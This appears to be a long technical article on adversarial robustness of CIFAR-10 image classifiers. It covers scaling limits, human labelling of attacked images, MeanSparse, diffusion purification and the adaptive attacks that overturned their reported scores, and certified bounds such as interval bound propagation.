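| 2021 | 100 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Another of their networks trained on 300 million generated images and no CIFAR-10 photographs. It reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy, both higher than Wang's network.

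### The cost of going further

With perfect images (an FID of zero), unlimited data and a network of unlimited size, the formula gives a loss of 0.48, which corresponds to about 90% accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take about $10^{30}$ operations. Running them would take 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time 3,000 years. The best network for that much computation, according to the formula, would have nearly 3 trillion weights and train on about 45 trillion images. The 2024 record took about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations.

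The figure of $10^{30}$ operations depends heavily on the target accuracy, because the curve is almost flat at that point. With perfect images, the formula gives about 86% at $10^{25}$ operations and 89% at $10^{30}$, so the last three points require 100,000 times as much computation. Perfect images don't exist, however, and with images as good as those available in 2024, the limit is about 84%.

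In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti and colleagues studied the same question on a smaller scale, without accounting for image quality. According to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), both teams concluded that scale alone is not a full solution for image classifiers. Progress since then fits that view. In 2026, Bunzel found that the top score on RobustBench was only 75.28%.

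An alternative is to train more efficiently. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from using a diffusion model's internal representations as well as its generated images. These representations are partly robust, and the classifier learns to match them during adversarial training.

### Images that fool people too

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack, including those it misclassified even before the attack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions with no time limit, marked their confidence as low or high, and then labelled the originals. OpenAI's GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

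On average, the three people chose the correct label for about 64% of the attacked images, some 25 points less than for the originals. GPT-4 managed 44%. If people would also label the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be

$$\frac{7371 + 0.637 \times 2629}{10000} \approx 90.46\%.$$

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network. For example, the attack had made one horse look like a dog. Most of the remaining invalid images showed nothing recognisable. Without the invalid images, the network's score is 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%.

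This correction is slightly generous because the raters looked for invalid images only among the network's errors, so removing them could only raise its score. Some of the 7,371 images that the network got right may be just as unrecognisable to people. Removing 300 of those as well would give a score of 78.8%, so the effect is probably small. A bigger problem for a leaderboard is that AutoAttack alters the images differently for each network. The 727 images therefore can't be removed from the test set for everyone, and each new model would need its own human raters.

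### How firm is the limit near 90%?

The formula's limit and the human estimate agree closely, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat each as support for the other. But the human estimate is based on three people from the team testing the idea, and on the assumption that people would make no mistakes on the 7,371 images those three never saw. If people mislabelled 5% of those images, human accuracy would be 86.8%.

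The two numbers also measure different things. The limit applies to a network under an attack designed for that network. The people saw images designed to fool a network, and an attacker who could target human vision directly would probably fool them more often. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this and say the human figure shows only how often the correct class is still visible.

Human performance isn't a ceiling for networks either, because a network might detect traces of the original object that people miss. The limit is unavoidable for every classifier only where the same altered image is within reach of two test images with different labels, because a classifier can't give both answers. The study did not look for such pairs. Gowal's theory assumes that no realistic image lies within the budget of another with a different label, but the horse that turned into a dog makes that assumption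 doubtful.

The extrapolation is the weakest part. The largest run behind the main formula took about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, so $10^{30}$ is four billion times beyond the data. Bartoldson and colleagues had three ways of fitting their results, and these already disagree at $10^{25}$ operations with good present-day images:

| Method | Predicted loss | Corresponding accuracy |
|---|---|---|
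| Power law without image quality | 0.50 | 88% |
| Main formula | 0.61 | 80% |
| Second formula, for images of any quality | 0.63 | 79% |

The power law has no term for a remaining loss, so whether there is a limit depends partly on the choice of formula. The second formula includes this term and gives a limit of 87% with perfect images.

Converting loss into accuracy adds more uncertainty. A network can have a loss above zero and still get every label right, so a remaining loss of 0.48 means 10% errors only if the linear relationship between loss and accuracy holds far below any observed loss. Extrapolating from an FID of 1.65 to zero is also uncertain, because FID ranked StyleGAN2 above DDPM even though DDPM's images were more useful.

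The invalid images are good evidence that 100% is the wrong target at a budget of 8/255, since anyone can look at them and see that they are invalid. The evidence for a limit of 90% is much weaker, and the true limit could be several points higher or lower.

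## MeanSparse and the 75.28% record

In 2024, Amini and colleagues applied their method, MeanSparse, to the Bartoldson team's record network. MeanSparse changes a small step in a trained network's calculations, without further training. It appeared to raise the network's score under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. According to RobustBench, however, an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers the score to 73.10%, which is less than the network scores without MeanSparse.

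### Replacing small deviations with the mean

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that show how strongly one pattern, such as an edge, appears at each place in the image. An activation function such as the ReLU then transforms each number. MeanSparse acts just before that step. It uses the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each channel over the training images, and replaces every value close to the mean with the mean itself:

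$$M(z) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |z - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ z & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and α is 0.2. Then ασ is 0.4, so every value from 0.1 to 0.9 becomes 0.5, and values outside that range stay the same. If an attacker alters the image so that a value rises from 0.7 to 0.85, the later layers still receive 0.5.

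MeanSparse relies on small deviations from the mean being more useful to an attacker than to the network. An attacker can shift thousands of values slightly, which together can cause a wrong answer. The network's accuracy on clean images seems to depend very little on these deviations. With MeanSparse, the record network's clean accuracy fell only from 93.68% to 93.60%, a net loss of eight test images.

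A larger α removes more of the attacker's changes, but also more of the information in clean images, so α has to be small enough to keep clean accuracy almost unchanged. Choosing α by accuracy under a gradient-based attack would be risky, because a larger α can raise that accuracy either by removing harmful changes or merely by making them harder for the attack to find.

The gains under AutoAttack looked consistent on two CIFAR-10 networks and one CIFAR-100 network:

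| Network | Clean, without → with MeanSparse | AutoAttack, without → with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.68% → 93.60% | 73.71% → 75.28% |
| Peng's modified WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.27% → 93.24% | 71.07% → 72.08% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 75.22% → 75.13% | 42.67% → 44.78% |

On ImageNet, Amini and colleagues at first reported a much smaller gain, from 59.56% to 59.64%.

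### Why the gradient misses some changes

Inside the band, the output of $M$ is always μ, so its slope is zero. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along each path through the network, so a single zero removes that path from the gradient. A gradient-based attack therefore gets no information about the effect of pushing a value out of the band.

A zero slope alone does not stop PGD, which works well on ReLU networks even though the ReLU has zero slope for every negative input. But the ReLU has no jumps. When its input rises from −0.01 to 0.01, its output rises only from 0 to 0.01. In the example above, MeanSparse turns 0.89 into 0.5 but leaves 0.91 unchanged, so raising the input by 0.02 across the edge of the band raises the output by 0.41, a jump that the slope inside the band does not reflect.

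The effect is easy to see in a classifier that depends on this one channel. Let its score be $s = 0.8 - M(z)$, with "cat" for a positive score and "dog" for a negative one. A picture of a cat gives $z = 0.7$, and the attacker can move $z$ by up to 0.3. PGD finds a slope of zero and stays where it is. An attacker who ignores the operator when computing the slope, but keeps it when computing the score, raises $z$ in steps of 0.1:

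| Stage | z | After MeanSparse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| After step 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| After step 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| After step 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

In a real network, MeanSparse blocks only part of the gradient. If a channel's values follow a normal distribution, an α of 0.2 puts only about 16% of them in the band, and the rest pass the gradient on as usual. MeanSparse can therefore meet RobustBench's requirement that gradients are generally not zero, while a defence that rounds every pixel cannot. The remaining gradient also makes the masking harder to notice, because AutoAttack still breaks many images and produces a believable score, even though it can miss changes that depend on crossing the edge of a band.

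Square Attack doesn't need gradients and could find some of those changes, but it is usually the weakest of the four attacks.

### The attack that lowered the record

The attacker in the one-channel example used BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues designed for any layer, anywhere in a network, that lacks a usable slope. For MeanSparse, a natural choice is to approximate $M(z)$ by $z$, which is exact outside the band and off by at most ασ inside it.

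RobustBench lists results for both of AutoAttack's versions of APGD combined with BPDA. It also has such a result for the CIFAR-100 network:

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng's modified WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

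In all three cases, the network loses its entire gain and ends up 0.4 to 2.1 points below its starting point. The adapted attack makes the record network misclassify 218 test images that it had classified correctly under AutoAttack.

The comparison is reasonably fair to MeanSparse. The original networks have no such operator for BPDA to replace, so the equivalent attack on them is ordinary APGD, which AutoAttack already includes. Other strong attacks have hardly lowered the original networks' scores. MALT, a newer attack by Melamed and colleagues, made the CIFAR-100 network misclassify just one more image than AutoAttack did.

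It is less certain that MeanSparse makes a network *less* robust, because all these figures are upper bounds and a new attack might still lower the original network's score below 73.10%. But it plausibly could, because it magnifies changes that cross the edge of the band, a flaw it shares with the rounding classifier. Moving a value from 0.85 to 0.95, for example, is a change of 0.1 without MeanSparse and 0.45 with it, because the value leaves the band. MeanSparse erases small changes inside the band, but an attacker who can find the edges would choose changes that cross them.

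RobustBench lists the attack that produced the 73.10% figure but not who ran it, so it is unclear whether the test was independent of Amini's team.

### Which number is the record

RobustBench ranks its entries by best known robust accuracy rather than AutoAttack score. In a copy from April 2026, the unmodified WideResNet-94-16 is first with 73.71%, and its MeanSparse version is second with 73.10%. The MeanSparse version's higher figure of 75.28% still circulates because the leaderboard also shows AutoAttack results. In July 2026, Bunzel used that column and called the MeanSparse network the most robust model. Best known accuracy has risen 29.7 points since Mądry's network, from 44.04% to 73.71%. Using the 75.28% figure instead would make the rise 31.2 points.

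Large gaps between the two columns are rare. Only five of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 entries have one of more than 0.2 points:

| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.1 |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.1 |
| MeanSparse on Peng's network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3.1 |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.2 |
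| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | 0.4 |

All five change how the network computes its answer, while most of the other entries change only how its weights are trained. Some of the other 93 might also score lower under a stronger attack, since people tend to design adaptive attacks for models that look suspicious.

The stable neural ODE closely parallels MeanSparse. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) added a block to a WideResNet-70-16 that Rebuffi's team had already trained. The block computes its output by solving a differential equation designed so that solutions starting near each other stay close. The combined model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it ahead of every other entry until 2024.

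The attack that exposed it ran APGD on Rebuffi's original network and gave the altered images to the modified one, so it didn't need to approximate the new block. Together with AutoAttack, this lowered the score to 64.20%, about 2.4 points below the original network's 66.56%. The test is easy to run on any defence built on top of an existing robust network, because the attacker can leave out the new part entirely. MixedNUTS comes out much better because its developers ran an adapted version of AutoAttack themselves and reported the lower figure from the start.

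### Higher claims outside the leaderboard

No entry on RobustBench has a best known robust accuracy above 73.71%, but HyperAI's *Adversarial Defense On Cifar 10*, a list of published results, gives a diffusion classifier 75.67% robust and 89.85% clean accuracy. Such a classifier runs a diffusion model once for each class and picks the class for which the model removes noise from the image best. The noise is usually random, so RobustBench's rule against random outputs would probably exclude the classifier. HyperAI doesn't give the perturbation budget or the attack, so the 75.67% can't be compared with the leaderboard.

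Another contested defence is the multi-resolution self-ensemble, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan published in 2024. It gives a network several resolutions of the same image and combines predictions from different layers. It scored well under AutoAttack and also passed a test that many researchers find persuasive. An attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat", with no limit on its changes, produced cat-like features, which suggests that the gradients carry real information. Later in 2024, Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind TRADES) reported that the defence still masks its gradients, and that an adaptive attack breaks far more images than AutoAttack does. Gradients that are useful for large changes are evidently not always useful within a budget of 8.

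*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that the attack was also flawed. Its code let some changes to the image reach 160/255, twenty times the budget. Changes that large can turn any image uniform grey, so a successful attack of that size proves nothing about robustness at 8/255. The note reports that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when the attack stays within the budget, which is a much weaker claim than a record.

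Anyone could have caught the error by subtracting the original images from the altered ones and looking at the largest difference, which takes seconds. An attack counts as evidence against a defence only if its images pass that check.

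## Defences that clean or randomise the input

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to turn an attacked image back into an ordinary one before classification. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN did this with older generative models, and adaptive attacks weakened both in 2018. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model and seemed to beat all the adversarially trained networks it was compared with. Later tests lowered its score from 71% to between 17% and 39%, depending on the counting method.

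### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure handles each image in three steps:

1. It shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds random noise.
2. A diffusion model trained on unaltered images removes the noise a little at a time.
3. An ordinary classifier, with no adversarial training, labels the result.

The first step computes

$$x' = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon,$$

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and α sets the amount. Diffusion models usually rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1. At the setting DiffPure uses for CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. That is about 41 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, five times the attacker's 8.

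Adding more noise hides more of the attack but also obscures the image. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images can only get closer as the noise grows. Their proof does not establish how close the distributions are at a given amount of noise, and a rough calculation suggests they are not very close.

Noise of 41 hides a change of 8 in any single value, but the attacker changes 3,072 values at once. Suppose all the values of the noisy image are added up, with the sign reversed wherever the attacker lowered the value. The attack, shrunk to 7.6 per value, moves this sum by 3,072 × 7.6, or about 23,300. The noise partly cancels, so it moves the sum by only about √3,072 × 41, or 2,270. In the direction the attacker chose, the attack is still about ten times as large as the noise. If the diffusion model responds to that direction, it can reproduce the attack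 in the cleaned image.

### The 2022 result

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 images, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws. Robust accuracy was 70.64% with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and 71.29% with a WideResNet-70-16. The best adversarially trained network in their comparison, from Rebuffi's team, scored 68.56% on the same images. That network scores 66.56% on the full test set, so the sample was probably a little easier than average. With only 512 images, each score also has a standard error of about two points.

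DiffPure was also attractive because it did not depend on the type of attack. Against attacks that shift pixels rather than recolour them, it achieved 55.0% accuracy, while a network adversarially trained for the ℓ∞ budget achieved 4.8%.

In the same paper, Nie and colleagues also tested a method of removing the noise that used much less randomness. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. In hindsight, this looks like a warning, because the amount of randomness should have mattered far less if the cleaning erased the attack.

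### A gradient too large for memory

RobustBench's rules exclude DiffPure because its output is random, so the leaderboard offered no check on these figures. Other researchers also found DiffPure hard to attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles: gradients that vanish or explode over the long purification process, the memory needed to compute them, and the defence's randomness.

Memory was the most practical of these problems. Computing a gradient normally requires storing the intermediate results of every layer, and DiffPure runs a large network many times for each image. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes of memory.

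Developers of earlier purifiers often fell back on BPDA, computing the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing. This is a fair approximation for blurring or JPEG compression. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), BPDA works badly against diffusion purifiers because they substantially change even clean images.

Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate images by running the process backwards rather than storing them. In theory this gives the exact gradient, but numerical errors can build up. Suppose each step reduces a value by 10%, so that 1 becomes 0.9. Going backwards, the program adds 10% of 0.9, which gives 0.99 rather than 1. After 100 steps forwards and 100 back, it has recovered only 37% of the original value, and any gradient computed from the reconstruction will be wrong.

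Lee and Kim shortened the process for the attacker. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they computed the gradient through a short version that fitted into memory and then tested the altered images on the full defence. Their results for DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 were:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| PGD, adjoint method | 74.38% |
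| AutoAttack, shortened process | 63.60% |
| PGD, shortened process | 46.84% |

The shortened process gives only an approximate gradient, but it beat the supposedly exact one by 27 points. AutoAttack was also much weaker than plain PGD here, possibly because its step-size rule depends on how often the loss has risen, and in a randomised defence the loss can rise or fall by chance.

Putting DiffPure in front of a robust network did not help either, although Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination was stronger than the purifier or the network alone. In Lee and Kim's tests under PGD, a network from Gowal's team had 69.03% accuracy by itself, 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier, and 52.97% when the purifier used twice as many noising steps.

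Lee and Kim then built a purifier that cleans each image eight times with increasing amounts of noise and combines ten such runs. Its accuracy under their attack was 55.82%. The network of the same design that Gowal's team trained adversarially had an accuracy of 66.01% under PGD.

### One draw or many

DiffPure may label the same attacked image correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Nie and colleagues and several later teams cleaned each finished attack image once and recorded the label. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the defence labels attacked image $i$ correctly in a single draw. For $m$ images, such a test has an expected result of

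$$A_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i.$$

An attacker who can submit the same image $n$ times needs only one error, so the accuracy that counts is

$$A_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i^{\,n}.$$

The difference depends on how many images the defence classifies correctly on some runs but not others. The table gives an example with 1,000 attacked images in three groups. Its last column is for a defence that cleans each image ten times and takes a majority vote, counting a tie as correct.

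| Images | Chance of a correct label per draw | Correct in one draw | Correct in all ten | Correct by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 500 | 80% | 400 | 54 | 497 |
| 300 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | | 600 | 254 | 697 |

The usual test would measure 60% accuracy for this defence, but an attacker with ten tries would reduce it to 25%. Voting helps because an image that is classified correctly 80% of the time is almost never misclassified by a vote across runs.

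Whether ten tries are realistic depends on the application. A login system might block someone after ten failures, while a spammer can send the same picture thousands of times.

### DiffHammer and DiffBreak

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) counted an attack as successful if any of several cleaned versions of an image fooled the classifier. They also argued that averaging gradients over all the versions can mislead an attack. If brightening a pixel helps the attack on six of ten versions and darkening it helps on the other four, the gradients nearly cancel and the attack makes little progress on either group. Since the attacker needs only one error, DiffHammer concentrates on the vulnerable versions. It lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 22.66%, checking ten cleaned versions at each step.

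Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found that the earlier attacks had also been computing faulty gradients. They name several causes:

- Most programs averaged too few draws, because they processed them one at a time. Running them in parallel made up to 128 draws affordable.
- Rounding could make a program compute the gradient at slightly different time steps from the ones used in the cleaning.
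- DiffHammer's code used a faulty version of the shortcut by Lee and Kim.

The published results showed a sign of such faults. With ten draws, an attack that supposedly had the full gradient left DiffPure with 36.91% accuracy, while BPDA, a cruder attack that ignores the cleaning step when computing gradients, left it with 32.81%. An attack with exact gradients should have been at least as strong as BPDA.

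With the gradients repaired, a standard AutoAttack lowered the figure to 17.19%. For DiffPure with a WideResNet-70-16, the successive measurements were:

| Test | How a success counts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One draw | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | One draw | 51.13% |
| DiffHammer, original code | Any of ten draws | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Any of ten draws | 17.19% |
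| Kassis and colleagues | Majority of ten draws | 39.45% |

The two lowest figures understate DiffPure's robustness a little. The attack runs for up to 100 steps and checks ten draws at each, so DiffPure must label an image correctly after as many as 1,000 random cleanings. Some of these could fail even without an attack, since DiffPure mislabels about one clean image in ten. The majority vote better measures the attack's own effect. It gives DiffPure 39.45%, slightly below the 44.04% of Mądry's 2017 network, though with only 256 test images the standard error is about three points. The vote also makes an already slow defence ten times slower.

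Kassis and colleagues go further and argue that attacks tailored to purification, such as DiffHammer, are unnecessary once the gradients are right. Their results support this only partly. With repaired gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy in the any-of-ten count was 10.16% under DiffHammer and 17.19% under the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute the gap to random variation, but it amounts to 18 of 256 images, which seems a lot for chance. Under the majority vote the gap shrinks to three images, roughly as one would expect from an attack designed to find a single random draw on which the defence fails. On another purifier, however, DiffHammer had no advantage in either count.

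They also give a theoretical reason for the collapse. The diffusion model is itself a neural network, and its behaviour depends on the image it receives, so an attacker with accurate gradients can steer the cleaning towards a picture that the classifier gets wrong. The cleaned picture can look natural and still show a dog when the original showed a cat. This answers the common argument that purification must remove the attack because a diffusion model produces only natural-looking images.

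*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes a test in which the attacker knows the purifier's random numbers in advance. In this test, the purifiers were largely unable to remove the attacker's changes, and the paper concludes that their robustness had come from randomness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly found that purifiers rarely restore the original image, and more often smooth the attacker's changes or turn them in another direction.

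Kassis and colleagues then tried larger, smoother changes that affect neighbouring pixels together. These reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 3.13%, even with a vote over 128 cleaned versions of each image. But the attack limits how different an image looks according to a perceptual measure, so a pixel may change by more than 8/255. An adversarially trained network kept only 0.78% accuracy under the same attack, so the result doesn't show which defence is better at 8/255.

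### Guided purifiers

Cleaning can damage the picture, and some purifiers try to prevent this by pulling the cleaned image back towards the input. The input may be an attacked image, though, so the pull can also restore the attack. Lee and Kim tested this on a guided purifier called GDMP:

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD, shortened process |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
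| Squared difference | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

BPDA shows almost no difference in robustness between the three versions. A developer who relied on it would have chosen the structural similarity version for its clean accuracy and ended up with a defence that had hardly any robustness.

MimicDiffusion relies entirely on guidance, using the input only to steer the generation of a new image from pure noise. Its developers reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than Bartoldson's team estimated for humans. The input affects the result only through the guidance, which is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient. Standard software does not compute this by default, and the original attack left it out. When Kassis and colleagues restored it, accuracy fell to 25.78% by majority vote over 128 draws and to 2.73%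 when a single wrong draw counted as a failure.

### Other defences that act at test time

Purification is a type of test-time defence, which does extra computation on each image when it arrives. Some test-time defences change the image, and others adjust the network. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) cites a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues in which existing test-time defences failed under strong adaptive attacks. Most of them also took 8 to 500 times as much computation as running the classifier alone.

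Such a defence is best compared with the same classifier without it. Lee and Kim made that comparison for the stable neural ODE, which had a high RobustBench score that an attack on its underlying network later showed to be too high. The different underlying network they used had 53.69% robust accuracy on its own. Adding the ODE block appeared to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used the adjoint method, but with ordinary backpropagation it was 49.28%, so the block had made the network less robust. The robust accuracy of DISCO, which rebuilds the image's colours from local patches, fell from 47.18% under BPDA to zero.

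Kulkarni and Weng propose a method that needs much less computation. They observed that a successful attack shifts activity inside the network from neurons that matter for the true label to neurons that matter for the wrong one. Their defence runs the classifier twice. The first run gives a provisional label, and the second switches off the neurons in a late layer that matter little for that label. Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat has strengthened some "dog" neurons, but not enough to change the provisional label. The second run switches those neurons off, which increases the score for "cat" relative to "dog".

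If the attack does change the provisional label, the second run protects the wrong answer. To address this, Kulkarni and Weng average the first run over several noisy copies of the image. They report an average gain on CIFAR-10 of 2.6 points in RobustBench's standard evaluation and 1.5 points under adaptive attacks they designed themselves, for about twice the running time. This claim is more believable than most in this family, partly because the gain is so small. But MeanSparse also gained about 1.5 points until an adapted attack eliminated the gain, so an improvement of this size needs independent testing.

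### Claims from 2026

Researchers have continued to build purifiers. *TARO* (2026) reports that its method stays far more robust than DiffPure under DiffBreak's smooth, large-scale attack, which reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% robust accuracy. The method also withstood adversarial images made against one of those purifiers. However, the method's developers ran the test themselves, and their attack averaged over 20 random draws at each step, while Kassis and colleagues used 128 on CIFAR-10. More draws might lower the result.

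Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report a higher robust accuracy without using either method: 76.63%, almost three points above the best entry on RobustBench. Their network, OPL, has neurons that behave like coupled oscillators. Each neuron is a pair of numbers representing a direction, which turns repeatedly in response to neighbouring neurons. If an attack changes the directions of a few neurons, the others may pull them back. Before ordinary training on labels, the network learns to predict the features of one altered view of an image from another. The neurons start in random directions, so OPL is a randomised defence.

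Oscillators alone gave 64.98%, and the predictive training alone gave almost nothing. The result also depends heavily on how many numbers represent each oscillator. When Habibi and colleagues used four instead of two, clean accuracy rose from 86.81% to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They suggest that two-number oscillators are too tightly coupled for an attack to move them separately. The same pattern would appear if gradients in the two-number version misled the attack.

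The comparison with other randomised defences supports the new method less than it seems to. It lists DiffPure at 71.29% and the purifier by Lee and Kim at 70.47%, both under AutoAttack. PGD had already lowered these figures to 51.13% and 55.82% in 2023, so a high AutoAttack score is weak evidence that a randomised defence is robust.

Habibi and colleagues ran several further checks. Under PGD, accuracy was 76.51% after 50 steps and 76.10% after 100. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, accuracy was 81.81%. This is higher than the white-box result, which they rightly consider a good sign.

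Another check by Habibi and colleagues, however, suggests that OPL is less robust than their main figure indicates. They prepared attack images on a separate ResNet-50 and gave them to OPL, and its accuracy fell to 70.59%. The attack with full access to OPL had left its accuracy six points higher, which is among the clearest warning signs on the list by Carlini's team. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower their figure, but their own transfer test already lowers it to about three points below the record of 73.71%.

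## Certified accuracy from bounds on the network's layers

A proof can confirm a claim like the one for OPL, at least for the images it covers, but an attack cannot. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example of what attacks can miss in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran PGD on a picture of a handwritten eight, with 200 steps from each of ten random starts, and a small network still classified it correctly. An exhaustive search then found an allowed version of the picture that the network classified as a two.

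Most proofs avoid such a search by computing, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron can take while the attacker stays within the budget. If the ranges in the final layer rule out every wrong label, the image counts towards certified accuracy.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to compute such ranges is interval bound propagation (IBP). Suppose a neuron computes $2a - 3b + 1$, where $a$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ is between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is smallest when $a$ is smallest and $b$ is largest, which gives 0.8 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.9. It is largest in the opposite case, which gives 1.2 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.9, so the output lies in [0.9, 1.9].

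A program gets the same answer faster from the middle of each range, μ, and half its width, $r$. For a layer with weights $W$ and constants $c$, these become

$$\mu' = W\mu + c, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the weights without their signs. In the example, the new middle is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.4 and the new half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. A ReLU never decreases when its input rises, so the program only has to apply it to the two ends of the range. Bounding the whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

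The ranges always contain every value the neurons can take, but they can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy an input $x$ that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but IBP treats the copies as if they could vary independently, so it gives the range [−0.2, 0.2]. These errors build up because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

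At the last layer, IBP gives a range for each label's logit. If the range for "cat" is [2.1, 3.0] and no other label's upper bound exceeds 1.8, no allowed change to the image can alter the network's answer. If the upper bound for "dog" is 2.4, the ranges overlap and the proof fails, although there may be no allowed image that the network would label "dog".

Gowal and colleagues reduce the error in the last layer by bounding the difference between two logits directly. Suppose the "cat" logit is $3h$ and the "dog" logit is $2h$, where $h$ lies in [1, 2]. Their separate ranges, [3, 6] and [2, 4], overlap. But their difference is $h$, which is at least 1, so the "cat" logit is always larger.

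### Training a network to suit its bounds

Applied to an ordinary network, IBP usually proves nothing. Gowal and colleagues therefore put the bounds into the training loss. They give the correct label the lowest logit in its range and every other label the highest in its range, then compute the cross-entropy of this worst case:

$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

For the failed proof above, $L_{\text{IBP}}$ would use 2.1 for "cat" and 2.4 for "dog", which gives a loss of 0.85 if there are only two labels. Training can lower this loss by making the network less sensitive to the attacker's changes or arranging the weights so that the ranges stay narrow. It minimises an upper limit on the loss the attacker can cause, whereas PGD training minimises a loss the attacker may be able to exceed.

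Training failed when it started at the full perturbation budget ε, so Gowal and colleagues raised ε slowly from zero. They also lowered κ from 1 to 1/2, which shifted weight in the loss from clean images to the bounds. At ε = 8/255, certified accuracy reached 32.04%, compared with 21.78% for the best earlier single network.

They calculated that figure with an exact solver, allowing ten minutes per image. An image was counted as not robust if the solver did not finish and a simpler method could not prove the label either. IBP alone certified 31.56%. Its bounds are normally very loose, but the network had changed during training so that they were almost exact for it. At 2/255 the network adapted less, and IBP alone certified 44.12%, compared with 50.02% for the solver.

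### Convex relaxations and their barrier

The earlier approach, by Wong and Kolter, used tighter bounds. It replaces each ReLU with a region bounded by straight lines. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, its output $y$ satisfies

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

These conditions describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's bent curve. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Replacing the curve with this triangle, which is called a convex relaxation, turns the search for the worst image into a linear program, which computers can solve reliably. Wong and Kolter didn't have to solve it fully, because every linear program has a partner problem, called its dual, and any valid solution to the dual gives a correct bound.

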